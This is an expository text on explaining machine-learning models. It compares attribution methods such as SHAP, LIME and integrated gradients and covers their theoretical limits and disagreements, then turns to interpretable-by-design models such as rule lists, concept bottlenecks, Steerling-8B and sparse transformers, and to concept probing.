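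The marginal and conditional versions can give quite different scores. Suppose a filter flags exactly the emails that contain "money". Half of all emails contain the word and come from an unknown sender, and the other half have neither attribute. For an email with both, the marginal version gives "money" 0.5 and the unknown sender 0. The conditional version gives each of them 0.25, because every email from an unknown sender in this data contains "money", even though the filter never checks the sender. The marginal version avoids crediting the sender, but it has to run the filter on emails from known senders that contain "money", which never occur in the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, then assume that attributes are independent to simplify the calculation, which turns it into the marginal version.

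Even for a linear model, Shapley values depend on the reference. The filter in the first section computed score = 2m + u − 2.5. For an email that contains "money" and has an unknown sender, the Shapley values are 2 and 1 if the reference is an email with neither attribute. They are 1.8 and 0.6 if the reference is average mail in which 10 per cent of emails contain "money" and 40 per cent have unknown senders.

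An exact calculation needs v for all 2ⁿ sets of attributes. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, fits a linear function to a sample of variants, as LIME does, but with different weights. A variant that keeps k of the n attributes gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. With four attributes, a variant that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25 and a variant that keeps two has 0.125. A nearly empty email therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one. Kernel SHAP is local in that it explains one output, but the variants it relies on can be far from the input.

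### Integrated gradients

If attributes vary continuously, as the brightness of a pixel does, one can ask how fast the output changes with each of them. The list of these rates is the gradient. It can be close to zero everywhere when a network is already certain of its answer, since no small change then makes any difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x:

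IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline and path. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, every black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, even if the network recognises an animal by its black markings.

### Two filters with the same scores

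Two filters, AND and OR, check whether an email contains "money" and whether it comes from an unknown sender. AND flags the email only if both are true, while OR flags it if at least one is true. Both filters flag an email with both attributes and pass an email with neither. The email with neither attribute will serve as the baseline.

Starting from the baseline, adding "money" to AND's input first leaves the output at 0. Adding it after the unknown sender raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.5. With OR, adding "money" first raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding it second changes nothing, so the average is again 0.5. The same calculation for the sender gives 0.5 for both filters.

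Yet the filters respond differently when the word is taken out. AND passes the email and OR still flags it.

| Measure for "money" | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, weight halved for each attribute removed | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fall in output when "money" is removed | 1 | 0 |

Integrated gradients needs the filters to have outputs for fractional inputs, so the table uses m × u for AND and m + u − m × u for OR. LIME's coefficients depend heavily on how the neighbourhood is weighted. With equal weights, they are the same for both filters. As the weight shifts towards the email itself, they move towards 1 and 0, the true effects of removing the word.

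A sum of separate scores cannot represent a joint effect. The Shapley values correspond to the surrogate 0.5m + 0.5u, which predicts 0.5 for an email with one attribute. AND returns 0 for that email and OR returns 1, so the surrogate is 0.5 too high for AND and 0.5 too low for OR.

The scores do narrow down which filter is in use. Four yes-or-no filters are consistent with the outputs for the email and the baseline: AND, OR, one that checks only the word and one that checks only the sender. Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 rule out the last two, which would give 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. Using average mail as the baseline would also separate AND from OR. If each attribute occurs independently in a fifth of all mail, each attribute scores 0.48 under AND and 0.32 under OR. The OR scores are lower because OR flags more mail, which leaves a smaller gap between its average output and its output for this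 email.

### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and five other methods all solve the same problem. Each finds the linear function g that minimises the expected value of a loss ℓ(f, g) over random variants of the input. The methods differ only in the variants they use and in what g has to match. The table covers five of the eight methods.

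| Method | Variants of the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Attributes removed, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Attributes removed, weighted by Shapley's formula | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Points on the line from the baseline | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to every attribute | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same noise, as it shrinks to nothing | Gradients |

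Some popular methods do not fit the scheme, among them Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps from a network's internal activations.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If g is too simple to equal f, then however well g fits in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the worst-case error of the best simple function. Asking for the best explanation is therefore pointless without naming a neighbourhood.

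They also tested the methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 attributes. They changed the attributes that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction moved. Which methods did best depended on the type of change. When they set those attributes to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did.

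Even for a linear model, the methods can return different values. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recover the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients recover each weight multiplied by the attribute's value when the baseline is zero. If income has a large weight and an applicant's income is zero, the gradient for income is large and its integrated gradient is zero. Both are correct, because the gradient measures how a small raise would change the prediction and the integrated gradient measures how much income contributed to it relative to the baseline.

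A counterfactual also describes a model near one input. It is the input x with the smallest change that gives it a different label. The corresponding surrogate is a constant, because every input closer to x than the counterfactual gets the same label as x. The counterfactual depends on how we measure the size of a change. If each altered attribute counts as one step, AND has two counterfactuals one step from the email, one without "money" and one with a known sender. OR has a single counterfactual two steps away, which changes both attributes. Counterfactuals therefore distinguish the two filters, even though their Shapley values are the same.

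Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that practical search algorithms don't guarantee finding the smallest change to an input that changes its label. They return some nearby input with a different label, without establishing how the model behaves between the two inputs.

### What one can infer from an attribution

A Shapley value of zero does not, in general, mean that changing the attribute would leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose a filter flags emails that have exactly one of two attributes. For an email with both, compared with a baseline email that has neither, both Shapley values are 0, yet removing either attribute would get the email flagged. People still usually read an attribution as a guide to what would happen if an attribute changed. In a 2021 study of cancer trials, for example, Liu and colleagues took Shapley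 values close to zero to mean that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the trial's measured benefit.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such failures are common to all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-attribute functions, each attribute gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

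There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the attribute must vary continuously around x, and the baseline must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near x and any number φ, some model in the class has that behaviour and the attribute's score is exactly φ. If a model depends only on this attribute, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline. Raising or lowering the model's outputs away from x shifts that average, so the score can be set to φ without changing the model near x.

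For example, let f(x) = x² − x and let the baseline inputs be spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the average output over the baseline is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75. Raising x above 1 would raise the output, so a user would be wrong to take the negative score to mean that a higher x would lower it.

The main theorem expresses this as a limit on tests. Suppose a user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the test's success rates when the one or the other is true, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. Then

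specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin toss achieves as much. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that attributions mislead people about the models they actually use. It establishes that an attribution can't by itself justify the inference, and that a user needs to know something else about the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, training ten on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one attribute at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether attributions could predict if raising the attribute would increase the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did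 much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

For vanishingly small changes, the gradient is provably correct. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model. In their example, a user wants to know whether a network reacts to a ten-pixel watermark. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a reaction more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For the two spam filters, a single run without "money" is enough.

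Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for more methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other inputs that the prediction alone allows. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth. A deep enough tree can produce the given scores and still return any outputs on any finite sample of other inputs. Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Both methods become informative if the user knows that the model is simple, for example that the gradient changes slowly or that the tree has limited depth. The scores could narrow down the spam filters above because only four were possible.

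Günther and colleagues' criterion is strict because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A network trained on real data is unlikely to be one of the odd functions in their proofs, and a developer looking for bugs may find a hint useful if it is usually right. They accept this use, but object to legal and safety-critical uses, where people expect an explanation they can rely on.

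### How often the methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much the methods' explanations differ in practice. They had interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees did not mind if the methods gave different scores, but they did mind if the methods gave different top attributes, ranked them in a different order, or gave them different signs.

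Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. Some of the models predicted defendants' risk scores from 7 attributes or credit risk from 20. Others predicted the topics of news sentences or the objects in photographs. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the attributes in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

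For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants. Disagreement was greater for text, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of a sentence's top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the unit scored. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored superpixels (groups of adjacent pixels), and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

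The pattern of agreement fits Han and colleagues' account. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different groups disagreed strongly. Han and colleagues found similar clusters on their life-expectancy data. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different quantities, and it doesn't prove that any method is wrong. It becomes a problem when people interpret all of these quantities as "importance".

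*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHAP and LIME produced stable feature rankings on an ordinary classification task, with a rank correlation of 0.86. When a language-model agent failed at a multi-step task, the same methods did not reliably identify the step that had gone wrong, but an analysis of the agent's logs did. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them.

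However, agreement between methods is weak evidence that an inference is sound. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on both AND and OR, but a user of either method still would not know what the model would predict without "money".

### Attributions as descriptive statistics

One reply to these results is that they refute a way of reading attributions, not the attributions themselves. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating explanations as statistics of functions. An attribution reduces a function to a short list of scores, much as a mean reduces a list of numbers to one number. Incomes of 50 and 50 have the same mean as incomes of 0 and 100. The mean is correct in both cases, but it does not show how the incomes are spread.

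Read in this way, each method answers a question of its own:

- The gradient answers how fast the output changes, per unit, if one attribute changes very slightly.
- A LIME coefficient answers how much an attribute contributes in the linear function that best fits the model's outputs on a stated set of variants.
- A Shapley value answers how much the output changes on average when one adds an attribute to the others in random order, given a stated way of filling in what is absent.
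- An integrated gradient answers how much of the difference from the baseline output builds up through one attribute along a stated path.
- A counterfactual answers which change would be enough to get a different label.

Under this reading, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 correctly describe both AND and OR. The two attributes play equal parts in each filter, so each receives half of the difference between flagging and passing.

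Bordt and colleagues are more critical of attributions than this reply suggests. They say a statistic has an interpretation only if it clearly captures a question people already have. In their view, counterfactuals meet this condition, but most attributions don't. Attribution methods are all meant to find the "important" attributes, but their results diverge, so they can't all capture the same idea of importance. Defining an attribution precisely, such as by an average over random orderings, doesn't solve this problem, because few users want to know that average.

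The formula does sometimes answer the user's question. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per attribute, the marginal version of SHAP returns each function's value minus its average. A bank that used such a model could correctly tell an applicant that their income added 12 points compared with the average applicant, but it would have to know that the model has this form.

Some questions are better answered with statistics other than attributions. Bordt and colleagues object to using attributions to check whether a model is fair, since a score of zero for ethnicity doesn't show that the model treats ethnic groups alike. Calculating a fairness measure is a better way to check this.

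### Effects on the model and effects in the world

All of these methods describe the model rather than the thing it predicts. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes an image classifier that had won a well-known competition and recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on many of the horse photographs. An attribution that highlights the watermark gives accurate information about the classifier but none about horses, and it exposed a fault that had gone unnoticed for years.

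The mistake is harder to spot when the attribute is a plausible cause. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of stroke and blood pressure gets a high score. A doctor may conclude that lowering the patient's blood pressure would lower the risk. But the model could rely on blood pressure only because it tends to accompany something else, such as age or kidney disease. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions, which hold even less often.

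Changing one number in the input also differs from changing a person's circumstances. Suppose a counterfactual shows that an extra £5,000 of income would have led to a loan applicant's approval. The applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again. The model now receives a higher income but also a much shorter time in the current job, so it may reject the application again. The counterfactual was correct about the input it described, but the applicant could not produce exactly that input.

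Running the model on more variants can show how it would respond to any particular application, but not whether a higher income would make this applicant more likely to repay. That depends on the applicant, not the model, so a bank would need evidence about borrowers whose incomes changed.

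## Building the model to be interpretable from the start

The alternative to explaining a complex model is to use a readable one instead. A bank that decided on loans with a short points table, for example, would not need LIME or SHAP. The table would be the model, so anyone could add up an applicant's points and see what each attribute contributed. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued forcefully for using readable models wherever a model's outputs seriously affect people's lives.

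### Lost fidelity and lost accuracy

A decision tree used as a surrogate loses fidelity because it is simple, and its predictions differ from the other model's on some inputs. If the same tree is the working model, its rules describe its behaviour completely, and the only possible drawback of its simplicity is lower accuracy.

A decision tree can disagree with the network it approximates on many cases and still be nearly as accurate. TREPAN's tree for identifying promoters disagreed with the network on about one DNA sequence in seven, but using the tree instead of the network would have lowered biologists' accuracy by only three percentage points.

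The errors also affect different people. A surrogate with low fidelity misleads anyone who relies on its explanations, while a less accurate working model makes more mistakes about patients or applicants.

### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin rejects many researchers' assumption that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful attributes, such as a table of ages, incomes and previous loans. Once analysts have prepared such data well, she argues, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than much simpler ones.

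Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person. CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
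- has more than three prior offences,

and predicts no arrest otherwise. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The list is also less exposed to clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

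This comparison doesn't prove that three rules can match the best complex machine-learning model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, it would probably be readable if its owner published it. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as interpretable ones.

A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is closer to a direct test of whether interpretable models can perform as well as black boxes. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, a sum of separate functions of the attributes, and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as the black boxes.

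Rudin also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset understate the value of a readable model. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on any one version of the data. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions considerably. This is a good reason to build a readable model, but not necessarily to deploy it, since a team could then train a complex model on the corrected data.

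Some of the accuracy gap between simple and complex models comes from the algorithms that train the simple ones. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease task, for example, TREPAN's tree closed most of the gap between the C4.5 tree and the network, so the tree form itself did not cause most of that gap. CORELS avoids this problem with an exact search for the rule list that best balances training error against length. The search is hard in the worst case, but CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

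Rudin's examples don't establish how large the accuracy gap is today, because they predate tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on many tables before applying them to a new one. A rule list that matched the methods of 2018 may be less accurate than these models. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would provide the missing evidence. A stricter version would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

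### Rashomon sets

Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? One answer starts from the number of accurate models of any kind. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

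R(θ) = { f ∈ F : error(f) ≤ error(f̂) + θ },

where F contains all the models under consideration, f̂ is the one with the lowest error on the training data, and θ is a difference small enough to ignore. If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

Suppose F contains 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are accurate and 526 are simple. If the simple models were a random sample of F, the chance that none of them was accurate would be about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half a per cent. If only 100 models were accurate, F would need 5,156 simple models for that chance to be as low.

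However, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, simple models are not a random sample of possible models. Suppose emails have 20 yes-or-no attributes, each present in half of all emails independently of the others, and an email is spam exactly when an odd number are present. A vast number of complicated filters come close to this rule. But a decision tree that checks fewer than 20 attributes on every path does no better than a coin toss, because any unchecked attribute can reverse the answer.

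The paper therefore also considers a more realistic condition, that every complex model has a simple one within a fixed distance of it and that similar models have similar errors. If the Rashomon set contains some model and everything within that distance of it, it must also contain a simple model. Nobody can check directly whether the set is that large, because this depends on errors on all future data. But if several different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, that suggests that accurate models are plentiful and that a search for a simple one is worthwhile.

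Semenova, Rudin and Parr also measured Rashomon ratios on 52 public datasets, using decision trees of increasing depth for classification and polynomials of increasing degree for predicting numbers. On all 52, allowing more complex models at first reduced the lowest achievable training error, but beyond some point the error stayed roughly constant while the Rashomon ratio fell. Further complexity therefore added mostly bad models. The level of complexity at that turning point was often a good choice.

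### Why noisy data favour simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect to randomness in the labels. For example, whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on events that no database records, such as finding a job.

A small calculation shows why this matters. If each label is flipped with probability ρ, a model with error rate e has a measured error rate of

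e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = e + ρ(1 − 2e).

If two spam filters have error rates of 5 and 6.5 per cent, flipping 20 per cent of the labels raises their measured error rates to 23 and 23.9 per cent. The gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9, which brings the second filter within one point of the first. The measurements also become less precise. On 1,000 emails, the standard error of the first filter's error rate rises from about 0.7 points to 1.3.

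According to the 2023 paper, this uncertainty makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Analysts notice that these models do worse on held-out data and switch to a simpler type with a larger Rashomon ratio, meaning that a larger share of its models are nearly as good as the best one. The researchers simulated this choice by adding label noise to real datasets and selecting the decision tree depth that performed best on held-out data. The selected depth fell as the noise increased. Simpler types of model also had larger Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets.

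A higher ratio within a simpler type of model does not by itself show that the best simple model performs as well as the best complex one. That has to be tested on held-out data. The argument also depends on the amount of data. In the paper's bound on the gap between training error and true error, the effect of noise shrinks as the number of examples grows, so a complex model may regain an advantage with enough data.

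A large Rashomon set also limits what we can learn about the world from a readable model. The CORELS list relies on age, sex and prior offences, but an equally accurate list might use other attributes. So although the CORELS rules fully describe how the list classifies defendants, they are weak evidence about why people reoffend.

### When the formula is readable but its inputs are not

Even a short rule list doesn't help Alice if its inputs are technical attributes, as they usually are for images and text. Rudin describes a partial solution for images, a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to get a score for each species, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from. The addition is easy to follow, but a deep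 network calculates the similarities, so a user can see that two heads count as similar without knowing in what respect.

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, use named concepts instead. A first stage estimates how strongly each concept is present in the input, and a second stage calculates the output from those estimates alone. In a spam filter, the first stage might score an email for "urgent tone" and "request for payment", and the second might multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. Training requires people or another model to label the examples with the concepts as well as the correct outputs.

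The weakness of this design is leakage: a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose the second stage marks an email as spam if its "urgent tone" score is above 0.8. If developers train both stages together, the first may learn to give 0.9 to urgent emails that contain a link and 0.7 to urgent emails that don't. Both scores correctly indicate urgency, so a test of the concept would find no errors. But whether an urgent email is marked as spam now depends on the link, while a user who reads the formula would think it depends on how urgent the email is.

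In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe leakage as a failure of meaning rather than of cause. The formula still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the score, but the score's name does not fully describe what it represents.

As a remedy, Koh and colleagues train the first stage only on the concept labels, so training does not reward it for encoding other information that helps identify spam. Its graded scores may still vary with the presence of a link if links are common in urgent emails. Rounding every score to yes or no would prevent the leak in this example, but it would also discard the degree of certainty in each score.

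A bottleneck can also lose accuracy because its list of concepts is incomplete. Some later designs therefore add unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels. These can recover the lost accuracy, but they put technical attributes back into the formula.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied this approach to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They built a library of about 33,700 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones of voice, and trained a separate model to label the training text with these concepts. Steerling-8B also has about three times as many unnamed concepts.

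Before a language model chooses a token (a word or part of a word), it computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, h. Steerling-8B divides this into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is that of the unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The score for a candidate token y is then

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y,

where W_y is a list of learned weights for that token. Each concept's share of the score can be read off exactly. If "cookery" has an activation of 0.8 and adds 2.5 to the score of "oven" when fully active, it contributes 2.0.

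The division is exact because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss. It therefore removes no information from h, so training has to make the model use the concepts. The developers penalised the model for misidentifying labelled concepts and randomly dropped ε during training, so that the model could not depend on it. The constraint applies only to the last step. A user can see that "cookery" raised the score of "oven", but not how the earlier layers determined that "cookery" was present.

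The team measured interpretability in four ways: how well the model detects the labelled concepts, how far the named and unnamed parts overlap, how much of a token's score comes from concepts rather than the remainder, and whether the tokens a concept promotes match its name. In smaller models, all four improved with training compute. After a second stage of training, concepts accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the components of Steerling-8B's token scores. A language model rated how well the promoted tokens matched the concept names at an average of 3.77 out of 5.

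The 87.6 per cent is easy to misread because it counts the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. If the named concepts contributed 1 to a score, the unnamed ones 7 and the remainder, ε, 1, the measure would be 89 per cent, although named concepts made up only 11 per cent of the score. The developers note that removing ε would raise the measure to 100 per cent by construction. They kept it because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

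There is better evidence that the library's names make sense to people. In a blind test on 34 concepts, human raters saw words characteristic of each concept and scored possible names for it from 1 to 5. The library's machine-written names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. But the test assessed only the labels on text, so it cannot rule out leakage inside the language model.

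To estimate how much the concept layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of compute. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. Every model had the same concept library, so the layer made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at a disadvantage, and the developers acknowledge that it probably makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is.

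In its developers' tests, the full-size model, Steerling-8B, averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size from other developers averaged 57.8 per cent, ranging from 48.2 to 67.3. After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, while five other instruction-trained models averaged 45.4. Most of the other models had used at least twice as much compute, and their training data differed too, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

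### Weight-sparse transformers

Developers can limit the number of connections inside a model instead of giving it named concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

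The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuit a model uses for a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with all other units frozen at their average activation. The set had to give the right answer a typical probability of about 86 per cent. The circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights connecting these units. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

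The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and nine connections. One early unit is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The model then outputs the matching mark.

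A second circuit decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, two. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and the complete model did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a match on the original examples, because the researchers used it to predict an error before anyone had looked for it.

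Making a model sparse adds far more compute than Steerling-8B's design does. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. A circuit's small size is also only a rough sign of readability, since some units in the more complex circuits still took part in several unrelated tasks.

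One way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and learn maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. In an early test, researchers changed the sparse model's "quote type" unit from double to single and mapped the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. Used this way, the sparse model is again a surrogate, but it has to match the dense model's internal states as well as its outputs.

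*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. Explaining a weight still requires knowing what the units it connects represent. Unlike the concepts in Steerling-8B, these units have no names until researchers name them, and a name that fits on one task may not fit on another. When Gao and colleagues checked the string-closing circuit on all the training data, only some of its units kept a single meaning.

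## Testing a model for concepts people already have

Researchers studying the sparse transformers in the last section first found a circuit and then looked for names for its parts. Researchers can also start with a concept people already use, such as "striped" or "noun", collect examples of it, and look for something inside a trained network that corresponds to it. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this method doesn't require developers to build the model differently.

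*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing the part must change the predictions that depend on the concept. Much of the disagreement about these methods arises because people treat evidence for the first condition as evidence for the second.

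### Matching single units to image regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for concepts in the individual units of image networks. They merged several datasets in which people had marked where each concept appears, and tested every unit against 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours to objects and scenes. Each unit in these networks has an activation for every location in an image. For each unit, the procedure is to

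1. find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all locations;
2. mark the regions of each image where the activation is above that threshold;
3. score the match with each concept as the area in both the unit's regions and the labelled regions, divided by the area in at least one of them, with both areas summed over all images;
4. give the unit the name of the highest-scoring concept, if its score is above 0.04.

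If a unit's regions and the regions labelled "lamp" each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to name the unit "lamp", because 77 divided by the 1,923 pixels they cover together is just over the threshold of 0.04. Freiesleben objects that this threshold is very low, and that even the best examples in the paper only reach about 0.3.

The scores are low partly because of how the method calculates them. If "sky" covers 10 per cent of the total image area and a unit's active regions cover 0.5 per cent, the unit can score at most 0.05, even if it is active only on sky. A low score can therefore mean either that the unit mostly responds to other things or that it responds to only a small part of what people labelled.

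Bau and colleagues had better evidence that the matches were not accidental. They applied a random rotation to a layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units in that layer. This loses no information, since a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. They also asked people whether each unit's name fitted the image patches that activated it most. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71 per cent of the names in the last layer tested and 37 per cent in the first. When people had written the names, raters accepted 91 per cent in the last layer and 82 per cent in the first.

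None of this tests the second condition, but a follow-up study in 2018 did so by removing units. According to Freiesleben, accuracy on the affected classes fell by about 8 per cent on average and by 50 per cent in the most extreme case. Freiesleben considers this too little for units that supposedly represent concepts. But in one network as many as 37 units matched "airplane", so when one is removed, the others may compensate. Freiesleben predicts, but has not shown, that removing all 37 would also make little difference.

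### Probes and control tasks

A concept may also be spread over many units, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that detects the concept from a whole layer's activations. To probe the spam filter S for "urgent tone", a researcher labels 2,000 emails as urgent or not, records the layer's activations for each, trains a linear classifier on half of them and tests it on the rest. If half the emails are urgent and the probe classifies 90 per cent of the test emails correctly, the concept is decodable from that layer.

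Some of that success may be due to the probe rather than the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. Their probes had to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task and its accuracy on the control task selectivity.

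| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest one is also very good at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate, slightly less than on the first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

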